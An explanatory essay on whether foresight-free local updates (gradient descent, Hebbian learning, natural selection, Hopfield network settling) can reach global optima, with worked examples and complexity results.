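# Can local updates without foresight reach globally good outcomes?

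## What local updates, foresight and global optima are

A local update is a small change to a system that depends only on information close at hand. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern neural networks, makes a great many such changes to the numbers inside a model. In Hebbian learning, an old idea about how brains store experience, the changes are to the junctions between nerve cells. In natural selection, they are mutations, which spread through a population or die out. None of these processes involves foresight, because whether a change lasts depends on its immediate effect, not on what it might make possible later.

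These processes have nonetheless produced eyes, memories and software that writes working programs, all of which depend on many parts fitting together. A good deal of mathematics addresses how steps that pass or fail one at a time can add up to an arrangement that is good as a whole, and when they do not. Understanding it requires defining some terms first.

### Objectives, gradients and minima

Judging how well a process has done requires a number to score it by, called the objective. For a neural network (a web of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight), engineers call the objective the loss, and it measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. For a network that settles into a stable pattern of activity, the objective is usually called the energy. Lower is better by convention. Natural selection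 raises its objective, fitness, but this makes no real difference. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that flipping the objective's sign turns maximizing into minimizing.

Picture the objective as the height of a landscape in which every possible setting of the weights is a point on the ground. The gradient at a point is the list of slopes there, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way, computes the gradient afresh at the new point, and repeats:

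θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step.

An example with one adjustable number shows the difficulty. The objective f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x has two valleys with a hill between them, and its slope at any point is 4x³ − 8x + 1. If we start at x = 2, the objective is 2 and the slope is 32 − 16 + 1 = 17. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step goes to 2 − 0.01 × 17 = 1.83, and the objective drops to about −0.35. The slope there is about 10.9, so the next step is shorter, to about 1.72. The steps keep shrinking as the slope approaches zero, and x settles near 1.35, where the objective is about −2.62.

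This stopping point is a local minimum, a point that no small change improves. The global minimum, the lowest point anywhere, is in the other valley, near x = −1.47, where the function's value is about −5.44. Descent from x = 2 has reached the worse of the two minima and will stay there, because the slope is zero and the formula therefore gives a step of zero. A local minimum that is worse than the global one is called a spurious minimum.

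The top of the hill lies near x = 0.13. With small enough steps, descent from any point to the right of it ends at 1.35, and descent from any point to the left ends at −1.47. Mathematicians call each set of starting points a basin of attraction. Descent from x = 0.2 and x = 0.1 therefore ends in different valleys, and the starting point alone determines which one.

A stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero. With two or more adjustable numbers, it can be a saddle point, which is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The textbook's example is f(x, y) = x² − y² at (0, 0), where the surface rises along x and falls along y, like a saddle. A descent that arrives exactly along the x direction stops there, although the slightest change in y would start it moving again. Descent can also be very slow where there is no stationary point. The curve tanh(x) levels off towards both ends, and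 at x = 4 its slope is only 0.0013, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves x by about 0.00001.

### Three senses of "local"

Researchers use the word "local" for at least three different properties, and a process can have one while lacking another.

An update is *local in search space* if it depends only on points next to the current one. The descent above is local because the step from x = 2 used the slope at x = 2. The step would have been the same if the far valley had been ten times deeper or missing.

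An update is *local in the network* if the change to a connection uses only signals present at that connection. This restricts where information can come from, and brains seem to be subject to it. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) illustrate the scale of the problem with a violinist. If a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, were the size of a fist, the bow it should help control would be 1,000 miles away.

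The best-known rule that respects the restriction comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another. Hebb's book has no equation in it, as Baldi and Sadowski remark, but the simplest formula for the idea is short:

Δwᵢⱼ = η · sᵢ · sⱼ

Under the Hebbian rule, the weight between units i and j changes in proportion to the product of their activities, sᵢ and sⱼ. The rule is local because both activities are available at the connection. If active units count as +1 and inactive ones as −1, the connection strengthens when the two units agree and weakens when they differ. If they count as 1 and 0, the product is 1 when both units are active and 0 otherwise, so the rule in this form can only strengthen connections. The formula contains no objective, so whether Hebbian updates lower one must be shown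 separately for each network.

In a layered network, however, gradient descent needs a slope for every weight, and the standard way to get the slopes is backpropagation, which carries error information from the output back through the layers. A chain of two connections shows how this makes the update to one weight depend on values elsewhere in the network. Suppose the input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, so the middle unit has activity 0.5. A second weight connects that unit to the output, the correct output is 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss with respect to the first weight is then (output − 3) × (second weight) × (input).

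If the second weight is 2, the output is 1, the slope is −2 × 2 × 1 = −4, and descent raises the first weight. If the second weight is −2, the output is −1, the slope is −4 × −2 × 1 = 8, and descent lowers the first weight. The input, the first weight and the middle unit's activity are the same in both cases, so Hebb's rule would change the first weight in the same way. Backpropagation changes it in opposite directions because its update also depends on the second weight and the error at the output. Each step is still a small move down the slope at the current weights, so gradient descent with backpropagation is local in search space but not in the network.

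*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* objects that, in a large network, backpropagation makes each weight's update depend on the activity of all the neurons downstream, whereas biological synapses change based on local signals alone. The locality criterion in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) also allows a signal broadcast to the whole brain, such as a neuromodulator, but backpropagation still fails it.

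Whether backpropagation counts as local can depend on how "local" is defined. Baldi and Sadowski point out that if the error signal counts as a local variable once it has reached a unit, then the backpropagation update is a product of two local terms, much like Hebb's rule. That is fair, but it leaves open how the signal reached the unit. A stricter definition, which doesn't count the signal as local, is more helpful because it keeps that problem in view.

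Locality in the network also comes in degrees. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) searched for rules for a three-layer network in which each layer has access to only its own variables, to the next layer's as well, or to everything downstream. They tested the version with access to the next layer on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits from a single row of pixels. The rule they found reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for backpropagation with the first layer frozen at its random starting values. Freezing the first layer at the main directions of variation in the data, which a refined Hebbian rule can find on its own, did slightly better than the new rule, at 68%. Training at the largest scales still uses backpropagation and its close relatives, according to Al Mubasher and Awad's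 survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026).

Whether an update is *local in time* depends on how much of the past and the future it takes into account. For the past, *Temporal Regularized Learning* (2026) defines a rule as temporally local if its update depends on the current observation, the current weights and a bounded amount of stored information, however long the data stream has run. For the future, an update is local in time if it is judged by its immediate effect, that is, without foresight.

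Optimizing only for the next step can lead to a worse long-run result. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) examined greedy procedures that set the learning rate to minimize the loss one step ahead. These procedures cut the rate drastically to get quick gains in the directions where the loss curves steeply. The best long-run schedule keeps the rate high, makes steady progress along the gently curving directions, and ends with a far lower loss. In the paper's analysis, the greedy schedule is worse only when the gradients are noisy and the curvature is also very uneven, and it is optimal if either condition is absent.

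### Waiting and indirect strategies

*Ulysses and the Sirens*, by the social theorist Jon Elster, gives the clearest account of what a process without foresight cannot do. Elster wanted to warn social scientists against biological analogies, so he described natural selection in its simplest form, as what he called a locally maximizing machine.

The machine is a population of organisms, and its inputs are mutations, which are random with respect to what the organisms need. Elster compares them to misprints. Breaking the typesetter's glasses would produce more misprints, but there is no way to specifically increase those that correct factual errors in the previous edition. Each mutation is small. If it gives the first organism to carry it more descendants, it spreads through the whole population; otherwise it disappears. Each mutation that spreads changes which further mutations would help.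 When no possible mutation would help, the population has reached a local maximum of fitness. Several local maxima may be accessible from the same starting point, and which one the population reaches depends on the order in which mutations occur.

One of the two abilities this machine lacks is waiting, which means declining an improvement now so that a better one stays available. Elster imagines three forms of a protein, A, B and C, each better than the one before. A single mutation can turn A into B or C, but cannot turn B into C. If the mutation to B comes first, it spreads, and C can no longer be reached. A breeder who knew about C would have discarded B and waited for C.

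The other is an indirect strategy, which means accepting a worse state now to reach a better one later. This time B is worse than A, and C is better than both. Single mutations lead from A to B and from B to C, but C can be reached from A only through B, and selection removes B whenever it appears.

The curve with two valleys shows where indirect strategies and waiting each help. From x = 1.35, reaching the deeper valley takes an indirect strategy, because the objective must rise by nearly 2.7 before it starts to fall. At the top of the hill, small steps to the left and right both lower the objective, so a process that accepts whichever comes first may well go right and end in the shallow valley. If it had waited for a step to the left, it would have reached the deeper one.

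Both of Elster's cases work only because a particular mutation is unavailable. If B could mutate directly to C in the waiting case, or A to C in the other, step-by-step improvement would reach C. Whether such shortcuts exist has to be checked for each system.

Elster thinks people can both wait and use indirect strategies, a capacity he traces to natural selection itself. Investment is an indirect strategy because it gives up consumption now for more later. A patent system is an example of waiting because it slows the spread of today's inventions so that there will be more inventions to spread.

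Elster's claim about evolution is limited. He leaves out sexual recombination and random drift, and he grants that populations do sometimes leave a local maximum and reach a global one. A spare copy of a gene may mutate into uselessness and then into something better than the original, or a change of environment may open a route that was closed before. But Elster denies that anyone may presume such an outcome without evidence for the particular case. His two abilities, waiting and taking an indirect route, therefore make a good test for any mechanism that works by small steps. If the mechanism can do neither and still reaches a good outcome, something else must explain that outcome.

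### Three meanings of "globally good"

In the narrowest sense, a globally good outcome is the lowest value of the training objective. By that standard, x = −1.47 is the only good answer in the example. This is often stricter than necessary, since Dive into Deep Learning notes that local minima, or even rough approximations to them, are still very useful in practice.

A model's users care more about new cases than about the training examples, and the global minimum of the training loss may not be the best point for new cases. The same textbook draws one curve for the true loss, averaged over all possible data, and a bumpier one for the loss on a limited training sample. The training curve is lowest near x = 1.0 and the true curve near x = 1.1. Even a search that found the exact global minimum of the training loss would therefore end with a true loss of about −1.02, slightly worse than the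 −1.05 available.

The last meaning of a "globally good" outcome is the outcome people wanted. An objective is a stand-in for that outcome, and it can be a poor one even when performance on new cases, scored by the same objective, is excellent. Elster gives a biological example of how far two measures of success can diverge. Natural selection favours the amount of parental sacrifice that leaves the most descendants over a lifetime. Too much sacrifice for one offspring means fewer later, and too little wastes what the parent has already put in. If success is instead measured by how long the animal lives, the best amount of sacrifice is zero, and never reproducing would be better still.

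## How units that follow only their neighbours settle into a stable state

Elster's machine tests every mutation against one number, the fitness of the organism that carries it, but a network of simple units has no such test. Each unit changes its own value in response to signals from the units connected to it, with no measure of how the whole network is doing. Hopfield showed in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) that, under a few conditions, the units still jointly lower a single number, which guarantees that they eventually stop changing.

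The physicist John Hopfield was trying to build a memory. If a network's stable states are the patterns to be remembered, a network that starts from a damaged pattern will settle into the original. Biologists have since used the same mathematics to model how cells take on different types and how molecules assemble themselves, according to a review by Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*.

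### The update rule and the energy

A Hopfield network has N units, and the value sᵢ of each unit is either +1 or −1. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how strongly unit j acts on unit i. The weights are symmetric, meaning that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and no unit has a connection to itself. While the network settles, the weights stay fixed and only the units change. (Learning, which changes the weights as well, is a separate process on top of this one.)

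To carry out one update, pick a unit i and add up its input from the others:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

The state sᵢ becomes +1 if hᵢ is positive, becomes −1 if hᵢ is negative, and stays the same if hᵢ is zero. The same rule then applies to another unit, chosen at random or in a fixed order. Hopfield's units took the values 0 and 1, but converting between the two versions is easy and doesn't affect what follows.

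A positive weight pushes two units towards the same value, and a negative weight pushes them towards opposite values. Usually no state satisfies all the weights at once. The energy measures how far a state falls short:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The factor of ½ is there because the double sum counts every pair twice. A pair joined by a weight of 1 adds −1 to the energy when its units agree and +1 when they differ.

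No update can raise the energy. Because the weights are symmetric, the energy terms that involve unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The rest of the energy does not depend on sᵢ, and neither does hᵢ, since the unit has no connection to itself. If the update flips the unit, then sᵢ and hᵢ had opposite signs, so −sᵢhᵢ changes from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ| and the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. If the unit does not flip, the energy stays the same.

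The network has only 2ᴺ possible states, and it can never return to one it has left, because every flip lowers the energy. It must therefore stop eventually. When it stops, no single flip would lower the energy, so the network is at a local minimum.

No unit computes the network's energy, E. Each unit receives only its own input, but the size of that input is exactly half the size of the change in E that flipping the unit would cause. Because the connections are symmetric, unit i affects its neighbours' terms as much as they affect unit i, so its input contains everything about the rest of the network that bears on its next move.

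### A trap in four units

Take four units in two pairs. The weight within each pair is 1, and the weight between any two units from different pairs is p. With p = 0.2, the sixteen possible states fall into four kinds:

| Kind of state | Example | Number of states | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four units agree | (+,+,+,+) | 2 | −2.8 |
| Each pair agrees, but the pairs differ | (+,+,−,−) | 2 | −1.2 |
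| One unit differs from the other three | (+,+,+,−) | 8 | 0 |
| Both pairs are split | (+,−,+,−) | 4 | 2 |

The state (+,+,−,−) is a spurious minimum. The third unit receives −1 from its partner and +0.2 from each of the other two units, for a total of −0.6, so it stays at −1. The fourth unit receives the same input, and the first two each receive +0.6, so they stay at +1. All four weights between the pairs remain unsatisfied. Flipping both units of one pair would satisfy them and lower the energy from −1.2 to −2.8, but one unit has to flip first, and that flip raises the energy to 0. Reaching the better state therefore requires what Elster calls an indirect strategy, accepting a worse state first to reach a better one later, which the update rule cannot do.

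The rule also makes whichever energy-lowering update comes up first, even if another would lead to a lower minimum. From (+,+,+,−), two updates would lower the energy. Flipping the fourth unit leads to the global minimum, and flipping the third leads to the trap. If the order of updates is random, each is equally likely to come first. The four states where both pairs are split have the same odds after one more flip. Half of all random starts therefore end in the trap. A rule that always flips the unit with the largest input would do better here, because the fourth unit's input is 1.4 and the third unit's is −0.6. Under that rule, only starts in the two trapped states would fail to reach a global minimum.

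Stronger links between the pairs remove the trap. In the state (+,+,−,−), the third unit's input is −1 + 2p, which becomes positive once p is above 0.5. The two units in the other pair then outweigh its partner, so the third unit flips, and the fourth follows. With p = 0.6, for example, the energy falls from 0.4 to 0 and then to −4.4.

Larger groups make stronger traps. With two groups of m units each, a unit gets an input of size m − 1 from its own group and mp from the other, so the trap lasts until p exceeds (m − 1)/m, which is 0.9 for groups of ten. More groups also create more traps. In a network of twenty pairs, with a weight of 0.02 between units of different pairs, the 38 units outside a pair contribute at most 0.76 to the input of each unit in it. This is less than the 1 from the unit's partner, so each pair is stable at either value regardless of the other pairs. The forty-unit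 network therefore has 2²⁰ stable states, over a million, and only two of them are global minima.

### What happens without a shared objective

The proof needs symmetric weights, and a two-unit network shows why. Suppose unit 1 takes the same value as unit 2 (w₁₂ = 1), and unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1 (w₂₁ = −1). If the network starts at (+,+) and the units update in turn, beginning with unit 2, it goes to (+,−), (−,−), (−,+) and back to (+,+), and repeats this cycle forever. Each update makes one unit consistent with its input and the other inconsistent. No quantity that depends only on the state can fall at every step of this cycle, because it must return to its original value when the network returns to its original state. So this network has no energy function of any kind, and none of its four states is stable.

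Random asymmetric weights disrupt settling much less than the two-unit loop might suggest. Hopfield simulated networks of thirty units in which he drew wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ independently. They settled after roughly four updates per unit. Most often they reached a stable state, and fifty different starts in one network would all lead to the same two or three outcomes. Sometimes the network cycled between a few states or wandered close to one of them. Hopfield explained that each flip changes the energy by the sum of two terms. The first is always negative. The second equals the first when the weights are symmetric but averages out to zero when they are random, so it acts like noise added to a downward trend. In the two-unit loop, the weights are exact opposites, so the two terms cancel and the energy has no downward trend.

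Updating all the units at once also breaks the proof, even if the weights are symmetric, because each unit responds to values that its neighbours are changing at the same time. If every unit in the four-unit network updates simultaneously from (+,−,+,−), each takes its partner's old value, which gives (−,+,−,+), and the next update restores the original state. The energy stays at 2, although flipping a single unit would have lowered it to 0.

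Symmetric networks with simultaneous updates always end in a stable state or a cycle of two states, as Goles and Martinez (1989) note in *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating*. A falling quantity still exists in this case, but it depends on two successive states:

L(t) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ(t) sⱼ(t−1)

By the same reasoning, L falls at every step unless the new state is the same as the one two steps back. With this shared objective, the network therefore still settles, but it may end up alternating between two states.

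Gradient descent has the same weakness when two learners have opposed losses. Suppose one learner adjusts x to lower xy, while the other adjusts y to lower −xy. The slope for the first learner is y and the slope for the second is −x, so with a step size of η they move to

x(new) = x − ηy  and  y(new) = y + ηx

Squaring and adding the updated values shows that each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the origin grows by 1% a step and doubles about every 70 steps. The only resting point is (0, 0), and the learners spiral away from it, although each always steps downhill on its own loss. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. If the learners take turns, they circle the origin at a roughly constant distance and still never settle.

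This is a continuous form of the two-unit loop, in which a higher x pushes y up and a higher y pushes x down. *Vector Fields and Neural Networks* (Vilela Mendes and Taborda Duarte, 1992) shows that, among networks that change continuously in time, symmetric ones follow a gradient, while the motion of asymmetric ones splits into a gradient part and a Hamiltonian part. The two opposed learners have only the Hamiltonian part, so they keep circling without descending, like a planet orbiting without friction.

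### How long settling can take

The guarantee that a symmetric network stops does not include a time limit, but there is one if all the weights are whole numbers. Every flip lowers the energy by at least 2, and the energy can only range between plus and minus the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the number of flips cannot exceed that sum. For a hundred units with a weight of +1 or −1 between every pair, the limit is 4,950 flips. Large weights can make the limit too high to be useful. A single thirty-digit weight takes little space to write down, but it raises the limit to at least 10^29 flips.

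Some networks take exponentially many flips to settle. Haken and Luby (1988), in *Steepest Descent Can Take Exponential Time for Symmetric Connection Networks*, studied the rule of always flipping the unit with the largest input among those whose value disagrees with their input. They built a chain of modules in which a change reaches each module along two paths. One path contains a unit whose input is so close to zero that the rule flips it only after everything further along the chain has stopped changing. Each change entering a module therefore leaves it as two changes, one after the other, and the last unit in a chain of n modules flips 2ⁿ times. With thirty modules, that is over a billion flips. Each module's weights are twenty times those of the next module, so the weights at the start of a long chain are enormous.

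These same networks settle quickly when each step flips a unit chosen at random from those that disagree with their inputs. This rule is not fast on every network, however. In a talk called *Connectionist Networks that Need Exponential Time to Stabilize*, Haken described other networks that can take exponentially many steps, whatever order the units change in.

Even when an update rule is slow, another method might find a stable state faster. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) defined a class of problems for studying this question, called PLS, for polynomial-time local search. In these problems, every candidate solution has a set of neighbours and a score, where lower is better. A computer must be able to produce a starting solution, calculate any solution's score, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. It must do each of these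 in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The task is to find any local optimum, by any method. Settling a Hopfield network is a PLS problem in which the solutions are the network's states, the score is energy, and neighbours are states one flip apart.

A problem A in PLS is PLS-complete if every problem B in PLS can be translated into it. The translation must convert any instance of B into an instance of A, and any local optimum of that instance back into a local optimum of the original, both in polynomial time. A fast method for finding local optima in one PLS-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PLS.

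Johnson and colleagues proved that a well-known, elaborate procedure for dividing a graph into two halves leads to a PLS-complete problem. In *Simple Local Search Problems that are Hard to Solve*, Schäffer and Yannakakis (1991) proved that the simpler version, where neighbouring divisions differ by a single swap, is also PLS-complete, which Johnson and colleagues had thought unlikely. They proved the same for finding a stable state of a symmetric network. Finding a resting point in a potential game is PLS-complete too, according to lecture slides by Daskalakis (2017). In such a game the players have their own payoffs, but a single function improves whenever one player gains by changing their own move. The two opposed learners lack this kind of shared objective.

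PLS-completeness is strong evidence of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that no fast method exists. Nobody has found a general one. It would have to be ingenious, because it would also solve linear programming, and the first fast method for that was quite unlike local search. Johnson and colleagues showed that problems in PLS are probably easier than NP-hard ones, which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If a PLS problem were NP-hard, the classes NP and co-NP would be the same, and complexity theorists believe they are different. But this applies only to networks with symmetric connections. Haken and Luby note that finding a stable state in a network with one-way connections is NP-hard.

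All these results also concern the worst case, so a method counts as fast only if it is fast on every possible network, including those designed to defeat it. Goles and Martinez constructed symmetric networks of n units that need at least 2^(n/6) sweeps through all the units to settle, but they report that such behaviour rarely appears in numerical experiments, where the settling time is usually proportional to n. Johnson and colleagues report similar findings for local search in general, with local optima easy to reach in every study they knew of. For ordinary networks, the quality of the stable state is a much bigger concern than the time it takes to reach it.

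### Settling as a way to solve problems

In 1985 Hopfield and Tank proposed using these networks to solve optimisation problems by choosing the weights so that better solutions have lower energy, then letting the network settle. Their best-known example was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The network has one unit for every combination of a city and a place in the order of visits, so ten cities need a hundred units. Some weights raise the energy when a city appears twice or two cities share the same place. Others add the distance between consecutive cities to the energy, so among states that represent proper tours, lower energy means a shorter trip.

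The appeal of such a network was speed. *On the Power of Neural Networks for Solving Hard Problems* (Bruck and Goodman, 1988) points out that optical hardware could run it faster than conventional electronics. But the paper also shows that no choice of weights can remove poor stable states in general. Unless P = NP, no quick method can turn every travelling salesman problem into a network of reasonable size whose stable states are all within some fixed percentage of the best tour. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few experts believe. The result holds however long the network takes to settle. The proof relies on the fact that checking whether a state is stable is quick. If every stable state were guaranteed to be good, this check would answer questions that are known to be hard.

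Papadimitriou and Steiglitz had already found this obstacle outside neural networks. Their *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1977) shows that, unless P = NP, any local search with quick steps can end up arbitrarily far from the best tour. This too is a worst-case result, and Bruck and Goodman allow that some networks may do well on average. And for tree-like parts of a network, Pinkas's *An Improved Connectionist Activation Function for Energy Minimization* gives a modified update rule that is guaranteed to find the global minimum in time proportional to the part's size.

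It is also hard to predict how bad the traps in a given network will be. The four-unit example was small enough to list every state and work out where each one leads. For large networks, Floréen and Orponen proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Analyzing Hopfield Nets* that computing the size of a stable state's basin of attraction is NP-hard, and that even counting the stable states is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

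Hopfield networks were generally disappointing as optimisers. In *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, Watson, Buckley and Mills write that the settling process is, "put bluntly, not a very effective optimisation process". Hopfield and Tank let their units take intermediate values while settling, which sometimes leads to better minima, and later researchers added many refinements, including random noise. Watson and colleagues say that in most cases the network still relaxed into a nearby local minimum.

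They also observe that the same behaviour makes the network useful as a memory. In one of Hopfield's experiments, a network of thirty units stored five random patterns. About 85% of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, another 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. A memory needs many local minima, each with its own basin, so that different cues retrieve different patterns. If settling always led to the global minimum, every cue would retrieve the same pattern.

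## How Hebbian learning helps a network find better stable states

Watson and colleagues combined the two uses of Hopfield networks, memory and optimisation. They let a network memorise the stable states it reached while solving a problem, and its solutions improved. Eventually it settled into the same state from every starting point. That state had much lower energy than the network's usual stable states, and under some conditions it was the global minimum.

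### Settle, learn, restart

Each round of the procedure starts the network in a random state and lets it settle until no unit changes. Every weight then changes slightly, following Hebb's rule:

wᵢⱼ(new) = wᵢⱼ(old) + d · sᵢ · sⱼ

Here d is the learning rate. The next round starts from a new random state but keeps the changed weights. Watson and colleagues also keep every weight between -1 and 1.

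The energy is a sum over the weights, so it splits into two parts:

E(total) = E(original) + E(learned)

The original part of the energy uses the weights the network started with, and the learned part uses only the changes since then. The units respond to the total, but the starting weights define the problem, so Watson and colleagues score every state on its original energy alone. The total would be a misleading score because each Hebbian change lowers the total energy of whatever state the network is in, good or bad. With 100 units, the drop is 4,950d, or one d for every pair. A network that had memorised a terrible state would therefore score very well on the total.

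### Reaching a state before remembering it

One experiment used 100 units in 20 modules of five. The weight between two units was 1 if they shared a module and a smaller number, p, otherwise. When p is small, the network has 2²⁰ stable states and only two global minima, like the earlier network of twenty pairs. When p is close to zero, about one random start in a million leads to each global minimum.

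For intermediate values of p, the network without learning took about 100 times as long, on average, to reach a global minimum for the first time as the network with learning. In the time the learning network needed, a network without learning had only about a 1% chance of finding one. Learning must therefore have enlarged the global minimum's basin of attraction before the network first entered it, rather than the network finding the minimum by luck and then memorising it.

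The problem is easy to solve with access to all the weights, because they are all positive and so the best state has every unit agreeing. The experiment tests what the units can achieve when each has access only to its own inputs.

### How poor states can point to a better one

Hebbian learning helps partly because lower minima tend to have larger basins in networks built from many pairwise links. The network therefore visits these minima more often, and learning reinforces them more. But this only accounts for states the network has already visited.

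Watson and colleagues explain the rest by what the local minima have in common. Suppose a network has five modules, and all five agree in the best state. In each of five rounds, the network settles with a different module wrong. Any two modules disagree in the two rounds when one of them is wrong and agree in the other three. If the link between them gains d each time they agree and loses d each time they disagree, it gains 3d − 2d = d over the five rounds.

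If we count one link for each pair of modules, the learned energy is −10d when all five modules agree. In each state the network visited, six links are satisfied and four are not, so the learned energy is only −2d. The network has therefore never visited the state with the lowest learned energy. Each link was satisfied in most of the five visited states, although no state satisfied all ten links.

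Researchers studying memory have treated stable states that nobody stored as a nuisance and looked for ways to remove them. Some earlier researchers who used Hopfield networks for optimisation also changed the weights to keep the network from returning to poor minima. Watson and colleagues object that this treats poor minima only as obstacles, when they contain useful information about better minima.

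With 20 modules, each round gives much weaker evidence than in the five-module example. Suppose two units in different modules agree in 55% of settled states. Each round adds d to their link with probability 0.55 and subtracts d with probability 0.45, for an average gain of 0.1d. After 400 rounds, the mean change is 40d, with a standard deviation of about 20d, so the change has the right sign about 98% of the time. This estimate ignores the feedback that occurs when a stronger link makes its two units agree more often, which strengthens the link further.

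Watson and colleagues also showed this feedback in a ring of 100 units, connected by positive weights that fell off steeply with distance. At first, the network settled into many short stretches of matching units. Neighbours nearly always agreed, while distant units agreed about half the time, so learning strengthened mainly the short links. This made the stretches longer. Longer stretches contain more pairs of distant units that agree, so learning then strengthened the longer links too. Eventually one stretch covered the whole ring, which is the global minimum.

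Watson, Mills and Buckley (2011), in *Transformations in the Scale of Behaviour and the Global Optimisation of Constraints*, studied a variant with a different kind of associative connection. They describe the outcome as a "low-dimensional caricature of the original system" that settles much more effectively.

Learning also allows steps that would otherwise need Elster's indirect strategy. In the earlier four-unit network, the trap has an energy of −1.2, and the first flip out of it raises the energy to 0. Learned weights can make that flip possible if it lowers the learned energy by more than 1.2, because the total energy then falls even though the original energy rises. The unit still responds only to its current input, so the step involves no foresight, but the energy landscape now reflects the results of earlier rounds.

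The restarts are also essential because each one moves the network out of its current minimum, which the update rule could never do. Something outside the network therefore partly explains the good outcome. But restarts alone discard all information about the minimum they leave, whereas learning preserves some of it, which then affects the next descent.

### When learning settles on a poor state

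If the learning rate is too high, the learned weights dominate before the network has sampled enough minima. In the ring experiment, the network reached the global minimum at a rate of 0.00003. At twice that rate, it got stuck in a state with two stretches instead of one, and every later start led to that same state.

Weak links between modules cause a related problem. If two units agree in 51% of settled states instead of 55%, the mean change in their link after 400 rounds is only 8d, while the standard deviation is still about 20d, so the change has the wrong sign about a third of the time. Getting the mean back to two standard deviations takes 10,000 rounds, and d must be smaller so that chance differences don't dominate before then. Watson and colleagues found that as p approaches zero, the learning network becomes almost as slow as the one without learning.

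However, failing to reach the global minimum makes little difference to the energy when the links are that weak. With p = 0.001, the global minimum of the modular network has an energy of about −204.8, and a state with ten modules at each value has about −199.8. With p = 0.02, the same two states have energies of −295 and −195. Learning is therefore most useful for links of intermediate strength, which are weak enough for ordinary settling to get them wrong but strong enough to affect the energy substantially.

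In the four-unit network, settling provides no evidence about which stable state is better. Half of random starts end in the trap, so the two pairs agree exactly as often as they disagree. The links between them therefore do not change on average, and more rounds would not help unless chance first made one outcome more common.

### Comparisons with restarts and standard solvers

Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, tested the procedure on a much larger scale. Their network also had 20 modules of five, but its weights had random signs, with a size of 1 within modules and 0.1 between them. They tried 72 learning rates, each with 2,000 sequences of random starts. Every run had 1,000 rounds before learning, 1,000 during learning, and 1,000 after it.

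Very low learning rates changed little, while very high ones made the network converge on a state worse than its average before learning. Rates in between usually led to a good state, but one no better than the best the network had already found. Only some rates led to a state with lower energy than any it had reached before learning, and which ones did depended heavily on the random starts.

At the best learning rate, about 65% of the final states were more than three standard deviations below the mean energy without learning. Only about 0.1% of states reached without learning were that low. But the learning network needed 1,000 rounds of learning to get there. Without learning, the chance that at least one of 1,000 random starts reaches a state that low is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Restarting the network 1,000 times and keeping the best result would do about as well by this measure.

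Keeping the best result requires something to measure each state's energy and store the best one, and nothing in the network can do that. With learning, the network returns to the good state by itself. This objection also doesn't apply to the 100-fold speed-up in Watson and colleagues' experiment, which compares how long each network takes to first reach the global minimum.

Weber, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks*, applied the procedure to satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. One problem was a puzzle about 50 people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, with 34 statements about who is which. The network found a consistent answer, but only after many rounds and with a learning rate tuned to the particular random starts. Another problem, colouring a chessboard,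 took 128 units but far fewer rounds. The procedure works poorly on problems that lack structure, and the puzzle's conditions, unlike the chessboard's, follow no regular pattern.

The researchers also had the network colour a map of South America with two colours, although the map needs four. The aim was to break as few conditions as possible. The network left three countries without a proper colour, but its result matched that of RC2, a standard solver. Weber and colleagues say the procedure cannot compete with such solvers on speed, and it does not guarantee the best answer. They suggest its imperfect solutions might still give other solvers a useful starting point.

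In a variant of the map problem where longer borders counted for more, the network gave Costa Rica the same colour as Panama, although changing Costa Rica's colour would have broken no other condition and lowered the original energy. Learning had altered the weights so much that the network settled in a state that was not a local minimum of the original problem. Cutting the learning rate to less than a third of its original value fixed this. Letting the network settle once more with its original weights would also have removed this kind of error.

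### Selfish agents and spiking neurons

The procedure also works in networks whose parts are not neurons. *Global adaptation in networks of selfish components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) considers agents that pursue only their own interests but can change how strongly others affect them. In a simple version of the argument, agent i's payoff is the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all other agents j. If i and j are behaving alike, sᵢsⱼ is +1, so raising wᵢⱼ increases i's payoff. If they are behaving differently, sᵢsⱼ is −1, so lowering wᵢⱼ increases it. The change that benefits the agent is therefore proportional to sᵢsⱼ, which is Hebb's rule.

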